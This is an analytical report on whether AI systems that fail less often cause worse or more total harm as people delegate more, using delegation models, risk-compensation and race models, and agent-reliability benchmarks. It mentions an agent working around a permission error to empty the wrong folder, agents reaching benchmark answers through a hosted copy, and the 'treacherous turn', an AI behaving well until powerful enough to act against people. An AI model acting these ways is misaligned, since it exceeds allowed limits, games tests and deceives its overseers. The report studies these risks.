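# Falling AI Failure Rates and the Rising Stakes of Each Failure

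## The claim, and the quantities it compares

AI systems that write text, write code and operate other software make fewer mistakes than they did a few years ago, and people give them more to do. Some of the added tasks are longer or more consequential, and in some the systems may act without asking anyone first. This raises the worry that each remaining mistake may do more damage than an earlier system's mistakes did, and that the total damage might even increase.

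Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant for commands to clear old files off a server. One suggestion in five is wrong. The programmer reads each suggestion, rejects nine in ten of the wrong ones and runs the rest. Later the programmer switches to an agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps and runs the commands itself. The agent gets only one command in twenty wrong, so the programmer gives it access to the live server, the one customers are using, and lets it work. A typical mistake by the assistant wasted a few seconds of reading, whereas a mistake by the agent takes effect at once.

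Delegation, in what follows, means giving a system a task together with the authority to act on it. (A reviewer who still checks every command, but reads less closely as errors grow rare, illustrates a different mechanism, declining human attention, which the analysis here holds fixed.)

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025 and that companies have deployed them far more widely as a result. It also says that an agent's failures can cause greater harm because people have fewer chances to step in. Together, these statements don't quite amount to a claim that failures are getting worse. Wider deployment means more use, but not necessarily riskier use, and the remark about agents compares them with other AI systems rather than tracking a change over time.

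### Rate, exposure, stakes and severity

A *failure rate* is the share of tasks, actions or hours of work in which the system does something wrong. The choice of unit matters a great deal, because one rate can fall while another rises. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of its one-hour tasks. Its successor has a 5% chance of failing in any given hour, and people start giving it ten-hour tasks. The chance of at least one failure per task is now 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The failure rate per hour has halved, but the rate per task has quadrupled.

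*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) proposes comparing organizations by their accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation. It objects to a definition that called an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. A chance to fail arises every second in most hazardous work, so an organization with deaths every day could meet that definition. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly defines reliability as dependable performance over a stated period and under stated conditions, which average accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) does not measure.

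*Exposure* is the amount of use in which a failure could occur. Its unit can be tasks, hours, miles or value at stake, as long as the failure rate uses the same unit.

*Stakes* are the loss that would follow if a given task failed. *Severity* is the harm an actual failure caused, measured in money, injuries, lost work or points on a stated scale. A task can have high stakes for years and never produce a severe failure. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, treats the stakes of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the tools the agent can use as separate factors in deciding how closely to watch for failures. Its examples of irreversible outcomes are money transfers and deleted records. For measuring loss, it is simpler to count reversibility as part of the stakes. A company whose database is wiped loses an afternoon if it has a backup from that morning, and possibly the whole business if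 it has none.

An *incident* is a recorded failure that caused or nearly caused harm. Some harmful failures are never recorded, and the severe ones may be especially likely to be missed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) derives 23 categories of delegation failure from 163,487 Reddit posts about using agents. In its follow-up study, 73 agent users considered the more severe failures harder to notice. These are perceptions, and users can't rate failures they never noticed. But if the pattern holds, incident records will miss a disproportionate share of the worst failures.

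### The arithmetic

With those terms in place, total harm over any period is:

total harm = number of tasks × failure rate per task × average severity

This is an identity because average severity is defined as total harm divided by the number of failures, so it yields no predictions on its own. How a lower failure rate affects total harm depends on how the number of tasks and the average severity change in response.

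*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives a looser formula from general risk analysis, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. Its "hazard" combines a danger's severity with its prevalence. That works for discussing risk in general, but the comparison here requires keeping the two separate.

The table below uses invented numbers for the earlier example of the programmer and counts each command as a task. A wrong command costs $1,000 if it runs on the live server, $200 if it runs on an unimportant machine, and a negligible amount if the programmer rejects it. In every row, the programmer catches nine in ten of the assistant's bad suggestions. Every row after the first has a lower failure rate per command than the first.

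| Case | Commands | Failure rate per command | Failures | Average severity | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, live server | 100 | 20% | 20 | $100 | $2,000 |
| Agent with authority over the live server | 100 | 5% | 5 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Better agent, same authority | 100 | 1% | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Better assistant, many small jobs | 500 | 10% | 50 | $20 | $1,000 |
| Better assistant, very many small jobs | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | $20 | $4,000 |

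With the 5% agent, there are a quarter as many failures, but total harm still more than doubles. If the agent's rate falls to 1%, the average failure is just as bad as at 5%, but total harm is half of what the assistant caused. In the last two rows, the programmer asks the better assistant about many minor jobs because it has improved. There are more failures, the average one is milder, and total harm can be higher or lower than before.

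The assistant's $100 average comes from 18 rejected commands at $0 and two that got through at $1,000 each. If only commands that did damage are counted, the average is $1,000 for both the assistant and the agent, so severity did not change. If all failures are counted, average severity rose tenfold. Both results are correct, so anyone stating an average severity has to specify which failures it includes.

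### Two claims of different strength

The *severity claim* says that average harm per failure rises as the failure rate per task falls. The stronger *total-harm claim* says that the sum of harm from all failures rises too. For total harm to rise, the number of tasks multiplied by the average harm per failure must grow by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. If the failure rate halves, for example, that product must more than double.

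This condition is hard to meet when reliability improves a lot. Engineers sometimes count reliability in "nines", which Hendrycks and Mazeika define as k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. A 90% success rate is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, so total harm rises only if people respond by increasing their use, weighted by the severity of failures, more than tenfold. If they doubled the number of tasks and each failure were five times as bad, total harm would stay the same.

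Hendrycks and Mazeika also calculate that an extra nine would make the expected wait for an existential catastrophe (one that permanently curtails humanity's potential) ten times longer, if such catastrophes occur at random at a constant average rate. They call the model simplistic. The constant rate matters here because it assumes that people won't use a safer system more, or for riskier things. The dispute over the total-harm claim is about how much of the gain remains once people do.

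So evidence for the severity claim is not evidence for the total-harm claim. If a new system has a tenth as many failures as its predecessor, and the average failure is three times as bad, total harm falls by 70%. The reverse inference also fails, because growth in use can raise total harm even as the average failure gets milder, as in the last row of the table.

The severity claim would still matter if total harm were falling. A small firm can absorb a hundred $50 errors in a year more easily than a single $4,000 error, even though the hundred cost more in total. At the extreme, Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that many risks become acceptable past some level of reliability, but a permanent catastrophe never does, because it must not happen even once.

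### Three routes to a worse average failure

Average severity can rise for at least three reasons, and only one of them is the delegation argument.

On the delegation route, people respond to a system that fails less often by giving it longer tasks, higher-stakes tasks or more authority, much as climbers follow an expert mountaineering guide onto routes they would not try with a novice. How far a sensible person would go is a question for a formal model of delegation, but the argument doesn't require anybody to make a mistake. Leveson, in *Safety-III*, describes a related effect in which a run without losses makes people overconfident. They believe the risk has fallen when it hasn't, and then behave in ways that increase it. A person on the delegation route, by contrast, may know the failure rate exactly and decide that the extra work is worth the occasional large loss.

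The capability route needs no change in what people delegate. The same mistake does more damage when a more capable system makes it. Suppose two agents misread which folder they should empty, and both run into a permission error halfway through. The less capable agent stops there, while the more capable one finds a way around the error and finishes emptying the wrong folder. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes a similar effect in pressure tanks. A stronger tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the damage may be worse.

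By the selection route, average severity rises because the milder failures are removed. Suppose a system produces 100 failures a month, 90 costing $10 each and ten costing $500 each. Total harm is $5,900, and the average failure costs $59. Engineers then fix 80 of the $10 failures and none of the $500 ones. The remaining 20 failures cost $5,100 in total, or $255 on average. Average severity has more than quadrupled, but total harm has fallen. It can only fall by this route, because no failures are added or made worse. Someone who saw only the two averages could easily mistake this improvement for the delegation route and be alarmed.

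Something like selection may be visible in the *Key Findings* of an agent-reliability project at Princeton University. The most recent leading models break the constraints on their tasks much less often overall, while wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation and some high-severity failures persist. Where a benchmark gives every model the same tasks, nobody's choice of what to delegate can explain such a pattern. (The findings do not say that the average violation has become more severe, so even the severity claim gets only a hint of support from them.)

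That suggests separating the routes by giving an old system and a new one the same tasks and permissions. Any rise in average severity must then come from capability or selection. Measuring the effect of delegation requires observing what people hand over to a system as they learn that it fails less often.

### Reliability and safety

All of this arithmetic starts from failures, but Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent much of her career arguing that a system can be unsafe even if its parts never fail. In *Engineering a Safer World* she defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an event that involves an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Under these definitions, a system can have either property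 without the other.

Her best-known case is the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would indicate touchdown, so the software treated them that way and shut off the engines, and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

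Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies the point to AI in response to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which he thinks mistook the reliability of models for safety. He argues that high reliability is not sufficient for safety, because an accurate facial-recognition system can work perfectly for someone who uses it to marginalize a group. He argues that it is not necessary either, because flight crews update AI weather forecasts with live measurements and train for sudden changes, so a bad forecast rarely becomes a hazard. The facial-recognition example is weaker here because someone intends the harm. The lander is closer to what can go wrong with an agent that means no harm and follows its instructions.

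The opening example also shows that a less reliable component can be part of a safer system. The assistant is wrong in 20% of its suggestions and the programmer misses a tenth of those, so 2% of all suggestions run as wrong commands. The agent is wrong only 5% of the time, but all 5% run. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) states the general principle that safety depends on the probability that the human and the AI fail together, so even a mediocre AI can add a lot of safety if its errors are only weakly correlated with the human's. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, and their misses are independent, only 6% of hazards get past both.

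Leveson goes further in *Safety-III* and writes that most major accidents occur while the system is operating with high reliability. That alone is not very striking, because a well-built system operates with high reliability nearly all the time. Her gun example is more useful. Firing a reliable gun away from oneself in an empty desert is safe, but firing it in a crowded mall is not, even though the gun is equally reliable in both places. Delegation similarly changes the setting in which a system operates, and a failure rate measured in a safe setting doesn't measure how much harm failures would do in the new one.

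It is less clear how much of the engineering method that goes with this view will transfer to AI. STAMP, Leveson's accident model, covers inadequate control across a whole organization as well as broken parts. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats it as an open question whether STAMP will be as useful for AI systems as it has been elsewhere. The distinction between reliability and safety holds either way, since it follows from the definitions.

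The vocabulary is not settled either. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a post announcing *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), uses "safety" narrowly to mean that harm is bounded when failures occur. This is close to what this report calls severity, and the post leaves it out of the overall reliability score. Leveson uses "failure" narrowly too, so a part that meets a bad specification has not failed. In her sense, an agent has not failed if it deletes exactly the records it was told to delete, even if the server held the only copy. When adding up harm, we have to count this as a failure, because the agent did the wrong thing in that setting and somebody lost the records.

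## What the theory predicts when a delegated system fails less often

A user who knows how often an AI system fails can work out which tasks are worth handing to it. A simple model of that decision shows how quickly the user hands over riskier tasks as the failure rate drops, and whether this happens fast enough to raise total harm. The model's numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real system.

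### A rule for what to delegate

Suppose the user gains b from delegating a task and loses L, the stakes of the task, if the system fails at it. If the system fails with probability p, the expected loss is pL. Delegating is worthwhile when pL is less than b, or equivalently when L is less than b/p. The user therefore delegates tasks with stakes of up to ten times the benefit if the system fails at one task in ten, and up to a thousand times the benefit if it fails at one in a thousand.

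Let N be the number of available tasks and S(p) the average stake per available task, counting the tasks that the user keeps as zero. The harm the system does is then:

total harm = N × p × S(p)

Here N × S(p) is exposure, measured in value at stake. As before, harm rises only if exposure grows by a larger factor than p shrinks.

Whether the total-harm claim holds depends on how stakes vary across tasks. It is most likely to hold when the distribution is heavy-tailed, because tasks with much higher stakes always remain to be delegated. This example therefore uses b = 1 and a Pareto distribution (a standard heavy-tailed one) with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 0.5. The share of tasks with stakes above x is then 1/√x, so a tenth of tasks have stakes above 100 and one in a hundred has stakes above 10,000. The example also assumes that the system is equally likely to fail at big and small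 tasks.

The user delegates every task with stakes below 1/p, which is a share 1 − √p of them. Adding up the stakes of those tasks (the integral of L × ½L^(−3/2) from 1 to 1/p) gives S(p) = 1/√p − 1. The average failure costs S(p) divided by the share delegated, which simplifies to 1/√p. Total harm per available task is √p − p. For 10,000 available tasks:

| Failure rate per task | Highest stakes delegated | Tasks delegated | Failures | Average severity | Total harm |
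|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2,929 | 1,464 | 1.4 | 2,071 |
| 25% | 4 | 5,000 | 1,250 | 2 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 10 | 6,838 | 684 | 3.2 | 2,162 |
| 1% | 100 | 9,000 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9,684 | 9.7 | 31.6 | 306 |

When the failure rate drops from 10% to 0.1%, the number of failures falls about 71-fold. The average failure becomes ten times as severe, which supports the severity claim, but total harm falls about sevenfold, which contradicts the total-harm claim. Harm from the tasks the user already delegated drops a hundredfold, from 2,162 to about 22. Tasks the user would not have delegated before add about 285, which is nearly all the remaining harm.

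At the top of the table, harm does rise as the failure rate falls. It peaks at a failure rate of 25%, where the slope of √p − p is zero. Above that rate, the system is given so little work that the extra work it gets after an improvement adds more harm than the improvement removes. With an even heavier tail (a tail index of 0.1), the peak moves to about 8%, and the same improvement from 10% to 0.1% cuts total harm by only 28%.

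With a fixed number of tasks, though, the total-harm claim can't hold indefinitely, because total harm must eventually fall towards zero as p does, however heavy the tail is. A user delegates a task only if its expected loss is below the benefit b, so expected harm can never exceed that benefit. The expected harm from any particular task also approaches zero as p does.

The number of tasks may grow, because a better system can make new kinds of work possible and cheap agents can take on jobs that nobody would have bothered with. In the example, N has to grow more than sevenfold to cancel the reduction in total harm. The worrying case would arise if N grew tenfold with the same mix of stakes. There would be 97 failures instead of 684, but they would be worse on average, and total harm would be 3,062 instead of 2,162.

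### Bigger benefits, other people's losses and wrong beliefs

This result depends heavily on the assumption that every task is worth the same to delegate. Moving a company's main database is usually worth more than tidying a test folder, but it is also more dangerous. If the benefit grows with the square root of the stakes, a task with a hundred times the stakes is worth ten times as much to delegate. The user then delegates anything with stakes below 1/p², and total harm per available task becomes 1 − p. As the failure rate drops from 10% to 0.1%, failures fall about 90-fold, the average failure becomes a hundred times as severe, and total harm rises by 11%.

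So the total-harm claim can hold with no growth in N. If benefits grow faster than the square root, harm rises faster too. With a two-thirds power instead, total harm rises about tenfold over the same range. In general, harm keeps rising as p falls when the power on the benefit exceeds the tail index of the stakes. But a user who bears the losses is still better off. In the square-root case, total benefit triples while harm rises by a ninth.

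That reassurance no longer holds if someone else bears the losses. Suppose the user bears only a tenth of the damage and the benefit is again fixed at 1 per task. The user then delegates tasks with stakes up to 10/p. At a failure rate of 10%, expected harm across all tasks equals the benefit, so society as a whole gains nothing from delegation. Improving the failure rate to 0.1% still cuts harm about ninefold, more than in the original example, because this user was already delegating nearly all the available tasks and had fewer left to add. Harm would rise only if the user's share of the losses shrank as the system improved, as it might when a firm first uses an agent on its own files and later on its customers' accounts. If that share fell from all of the loss to a hundredth of it, total harm would be about 46% higher at a failure rate of 0.1% than at 10%.

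A user can also be wrong about p. Believing that the system fails a tenth as often as it does leads to the same choices as bearing a tenth of the damage, so the numbers are the same. If the user always underestimates p by the same factor, harm is higher at every failure rate but still falls as the system improves. Harm can rise when the user's confidence grows faster than the system's reliability. For example, if the true failure rate falls from 10% to 5% while the user comes to believe it is 0.1%, total harm rises sevenfold and exceeds the total benefit.

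There is reason to expect users who rely on benchmark averages to err in that direction. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares an AI model's knowledge to pylons under a bridge, with the risk growing in the gaps between them. If half the gaps are 2 meters long and half are 8 meters, the average gap is 5 meters. But 80% of the bridge's length lies over the long gaps, so the average gap a user experiences while crossing is 6.8 meters. A user who can tolerate gaps of up to 6 meters would be wrong to trust the benchmark average of 5. Doubling the number of pylons shortens every gap, but the user still spends 80% of the crossing over the longer ones. If users in the delegation model understated a true failure rate of 10% in the same proportion, total harm would be about a quarter higher. In Gans's model, a user who can see where the pylons are crosses only the short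 gaps, and can benefit from a tool that would be too risky to use blindly.

The delegation model treats failures as independent, which is probably too favorable to agents. A coding agent that misreads an error message may edit the wrong file and then rely on the result. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, fit models of this clustering to 163 coding sessions and to 950 runs of a benchmark with conflicting goals. Models that used the history of earlier failures predicted later ones better than matched models without it. They call the analysis exploratory, and their labels for the coding failures are provisional. In their own delegation model, failures can lead to further failures, but the distribution of severities is fixed, so the average failure cannot become more severe. Clustering still matters because it can make the worst weeks much worse even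 when the average number of failures, and therefore the expected harm, stays the same.

### When a person would have failed instead

All the totals so far count only harm done through the system. They leave out harm from mistakes users make on the tasks they keep.

Suppose people do 10,000 tasks with stakes of $1,000 each and fail at 1% of them, causing 100 failures and $100,000 of harm. If an AI system that fails at 0.5% takes over all the tasks, there are 50 failures and $50,000 of harm, all caused by AI. An incident database that records only AI failures would show harm rising from zero to $50,000, even though total harm fell by half.

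Human error also changes what a sensible user delegates. If a person would fail at a rate of h, delegating adds a risk of only p − h, and the limit on stakes becomes b/(p − h). With h at 1% and b = 1, the user delegates tasks with stakes up to about 11 to a system that fails 10% of the time, and up to 1,000 to one that fails 1.1% of the time. At 1% or lower there is no limit, because delegating even the most dangerous task adds no risk. The average severity of AI failures could therefore jump as a system's failure rate falls below the human rate, even though delegating the most dangerous work then starts to reduce harm.

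This offset works only for tasks that somebody would have done anyway. If the better system also takes on 10,000 extra tasks with the same stakes, total harm is back to $100,000. With more extra tasks than that, harm is higher than when people did the work, although the extra tasks presumably bring some benefit. The comparison is also valid only if the two failure rates refer to the same tasks. A system that fails less often than people on average may still fail more often on the few tasks where a failure would be ruinous.

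### Developers who decide how far to push

Developers, like users, respond to a safer system. A developer can release a more capable model, or release it more widely, because safety research has made this less dangerous. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell set out a model in which this response is strong enough to make safety research backfire.

In Trammell's model, a developer chooses C, which stands for how capable an AI system is and how widely people use it. Others have already done an amount S of safety work. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or does not, and the probability of survival is e^(−C/S). More capability lowers it and more safety work raises it. If everyone survives, the developer gets a benefit of C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. The catastrophe itself counts as zero. The developer therefore maximizes:

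e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives C + k = S, so the developer chooses C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is below k. Putting this back into the formula gives a survival probability of e^(−(1 − k/S)). When k is positive and S is larger than k, this falls as S rises. For k = 1:

| Safety work S | Capability chosen | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 100% |
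| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% |

If the developer had kept C at 1, raising S from 2 to 10 would have increased survival from 61% to 90%. Because the developer also raises C, survival instead falls to 41%, and it approaches 37% with more safety work. By its own standards, the developer is better off each time, because it values the extra capability more than the survival probability it gives up.

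Trammell's explanation is that safety work reduces the risk of adding capability, so the developer adds more. In this model, doubling S lets the developer double C at the same risk. If k is zero, the developer raises C just enough to leave the survival probability unchanged, and if k is positive, it raises C further. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats safety research similarly in a different model, where one year of research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. Tripling S in Trammell's formula has nearly the same effect for a given C. Research that made only less capable systems safer would be harder to cancel out, because it would give the developer no reason to build the more dangerous ones.

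The model assumes that benefit grows in proportion to capability without limit. Trammell thinks this is unrealistic and also considers a case where C cannot exceed 3. Raising S from 2 to 4 still lowers survival from 61% to 47%, but at S = 10 the developer cannot raise C any further, and survival rises to 74%. Aviation may have followed this U-shaped path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once flying was safe enough to be common, further safety work made each flight much safer, and people had limited reason to offset it by flying more recklessly.

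The main objection to the model was that it needs developers who are already holding back a lot because of safety. If they are going at close to full speed, safety work can't speed them up much and simply makes everyone safer. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time and that his condition mostly failed, but he thought this could well change. If developers could build systems that promised enormous benefits but also carried large risks, they might hold back far more than they did in 2024, and safety work would then lead them to hold back less. His critic accepted that this could happen but added that much safety research helps developers agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that whoever is most mistaken about the danger will press ahead.

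I think the exchange leaves the theory in a reasonable place, but it is easy to take the wrong lesson from the table.

In Trammell's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 39% at S = 2 to 59% at S = 10. This is different from predicting that failures become rarer but worse. Everyday failures might still become less frequent while catastrophe becomes more likely, but a fall in everyday failures would not be evidence that the chance of catastrophe had risen.

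### What rivals add

A lone developer bears at least some of the risk it chooses. When developers compete, one that uses a safety improvement to move faster may win a market or a war, while everyone shares the danger.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe in which each company picks a point on a curve that trades safety against performance. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so that a system with the same performance is safer. But each company can instead use the shift to build a higher-performing, riskier system, and because each fears losing to a rival that does, competition can cancel the whole safety gain.

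Total risk can even end up higher than before, but only if the breakthrough helps at every level of performance and the contest between the companies follows a particular formula. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The model also has a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is too expensive to be worth pursuing. Companies already at the boundary can't respond to a safety gain by pushing further, so the gain always lowers risk. Small safety improvements are therefore most reliable at lowering risk when companies care little about safety, and least reliable when companies are somewhat careful.

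The same pattern appears between states. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Making the technology safer can at first raise the shared risk, because it tempts a state to deploy a more dangerous version. Past some level of safety, every further improvement lowers the risk. States that are more hostile to each other reach that level sooner, because it takes less to make them deploy the dangerous version. Even so, greater hostility either raises the overall risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

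Stafford and colleagues separate risk compensation, in which people take more risk when an improved system makes harm less likely, from moral hazard, in which they take more risk because the harm falls on others. Both are present in a race, but making developers pay for damage would directly address only moral hazard. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

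In both these models and the delegation model, how much of a safety gain survives depends on how much people were holding back before the system became safer. A cautious user who delegates little has much more room to delegate more than a reckless one, though the reckless user still does more harm at any given failure rate. A measurement of how one group responds to a safer system therefore can't be applied to people who were more or less careful to begin with.

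### The climber who is certain to fall

The most radical version of the worry comes from philosophy. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that if certain assumptions hold, measures that keep AI from failing are harmful and people should not provide them. *Philosophical Studies* published the article in 2025.

Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. Without it she breaks a few bones, and with it she may die, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk. The argument about AI has four premises:

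- Certain failure: a safety failure will occur. As a working definition, they count an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- Comparison: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
- Common decency: if we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

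The argument requires only that later failures be worse on average, just as falls from higher up a cliff are worse on average even though some short falls do more damage than some long ones. It doesn't apply to all safety measures. Its middle premises fail for sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, because sterilization doesn't lead to more dangerous instruments. Maintenance checklists may have helped to bring about larger planes and deadlier crashes, but Cappelen and colleagues think the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh this.

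They consider three kinds of reply. One comes from optimists, who deny that failure is certain. They answer that making disasters much rarer isn't enough, because a longer wait for the next disaster means a more powerful AI when it comes. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it can. First, every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Second, near-perfect safety requires ever greater precision, while causing damage does not. Third, if AI itself helps with safety, its power to protect and its power to harm may stay balanced on average, but even a brief swing toward harm could be disastrous, and it would be worse the later it came.

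Mitigators accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a net below the climber would. The paper argues that mitigation runs into the same three obstacles, and that some damage, such as deaths, cannot be undone. Mitigation might also delay failure until AI is more powerful. But the paper concedes that handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber get higher and also let her slow her fall, could be a great idea. Many real controls on AI agents have both effects. For example, a backup makes people more willing to let an agent work on a database, and it limits what they lose if the agent deletes it.

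Holists object to judging everything by the first failure. One version of the objection is that people learn from a serious accident and prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes each later climb worse too. They admit they have no decisive reply to someone who thinks a bad enough first failure would end all climbing forever. Another version is that the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues consider a dangerous gamble. In a third version, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we should, even though the first attack will then be the one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but doubt that AI catastrophe is certain enough for the example to apply. They add that AI that seems safe may attract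 more funding and so bring the catastrophe forward.

The village example does more damage than they allow. They say that holism challenges the comparison premise, but the holist agrees that safety makes the first failure worse. What the example undermines is the getting-worse premise, which treats the size of the first disaster as a guide to how the world goes overall. And doubting that catastrophe is certain is an awkward defense for an argument whose opening premise is that failure is certain. (A failure that kills 10,000 people is a long way short of the end of humanity, so the two positions are consistent, but the argument draws much of its force from the larger prospect.)

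The weakest premise is that failure is certain, because safety measures exist mainly to make failure less likely. Suppose that without a safety measure there is a 90% chance of a disaster this century that kills 100,000 people, and that with the measure the chance is 20% but the disaster would kill 300,000. The measure reduces expected deaths from 90,000 to 60,000. If both chances were 100%, it would add 200,000 deaths. The conclusion depends on fixing both probabilities at 100%, and so does the dismissal of optimists who merely expect fewer disasters.

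Their point about fallible people and devices doesn't establish the premise. It suggests that risk can't fall below some minimum, and any constant risk eventually leads to failure. But at a risk of 1% a year, the chance of a failure within a century is 63%, and it takes about 300 years to reach 95%. The dangerous period may also end. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* counts hazard only while AI is advancing towards a defined level of capability, on the assumption that AI still under human control at that level can help to make its successors safe. That assumption may be wrong, but if it is right, a lower risk before AI reaches that level means a better chance of avoiding failure altogether.

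One reader, who had only skimmed the paper, commented on an online post of its abstract that the safety measure its opponents most want is to pause or halt AI development. A pause would keep AI from becoming more powerful before it fails, so the comparison premise would be false for that measure. Another reader found the argument persuasive but noted that developers seemed to be rushing ahead without any promising safety methods. If so, withholding such methods would do little to keep AI from becoming more powerful. The strength of the comparison premise therefore depends on how much restraint developers would show, which is the same question Trammell's critic raised.

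Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that preventing small AI accidents may remove the warnings that would persuade the public to ban dangerous research. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to raise the risk of serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come. They also doubt that the strategy would work, because companies could present a small accident as a glitch they can fix, and a very large one might come too late. In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense, but only working hard for a ban after one has happened. Read that way, their proposal gives no reason to withhold safety measures beforehand.

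Sterri and Skjelbred think the biggest problem is that there may be no warning accidents at all. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to act against people. Users might see such a system's failures become rarer for years and reasonably delegate more to it each time, but its record would not show how it would behave once it had enough power. In the delegation model, these users would believe that p is 0.1% because it has been 0.1% on every task so far.

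## What tests show about how often and how badly AI agents fail

The delegation model depends on two assumptions, that failure rates fall and that the user knows how much harm each failure would do. Tests of AI agents support the first assumption, at least for the tasks they include. They provide much less evidence about the second, because most grade each attempt as a pass or a fail. An agent that misnames a folder therefore gets the same zero as one that erases it.

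### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* does record how severe failures are. Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds in a simulated database. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

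The researchers had each agent attempt each task five times with the same instructions. They also reworded the instructions, injected faults into one tool call in five, changed the format of the data and asked the agent how confident it was in its work. They used the results to calculate 12 metrics in four groups: consistency (whether repeated runs go the same way), robustness (whether the agent copes with faults and rewording), predictability (whether its confidence matches its success) and safety.

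On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, the least accurate agent fails 83.3% of its tasks and the most accurate fails 20%. The overall reliability score, which averages the first three groups on a scale from 0 to 1, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest models they tested, are more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

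Failure rates, the relevant quantity for total harm, did fall a lot. The reliability scores don't show this because the team designed them to be independent of accuracy. Outcome consistency, for example, is (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that fails all five also scores 1. As a result, the least accurate agent on the dashboard has an outcome consistency of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.83 of the agent with the highest overall reliability. Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability therefore comes from how reliability is defined.

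Benchmark accuracy has its own problems. While auditing its software, the Princeton team found that agents could reach the GAIA answers in several ways, and many of them went straight to a website that hosted a copy. The team has since blocked the routes it found.

Predictability matters for delegation because users need to know which tasks an agent will fail at, as well as how many. In Gans's model, the user who could see the pylons crossed only the short gaps. One measure of predictability is how often an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A coin flip would give 0.5. On τ-bench, Princeton's pages list 0.41 for *Claude 3 Haiku*, 0.57 for *GPT-5.2* and 0.72 for *GPT-5.5*. Scores on GAIA showed no such progress, and some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. Agents have become better at estimating their overall success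 rate, which tells users how much to trust them on average but not which tasks to do themselves.

### A score for severity

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm the violation could do:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

A violation on τ-bench might be refunding more than the customer paid or opening an account without checking the person's identity. P(violation) is the share of tasks with at least one violation. The second term is the average severity across only those tasks. The product corresponds to failure rate times average severity in the identity for total harm, but it counts only rule violations and measures severity in points.

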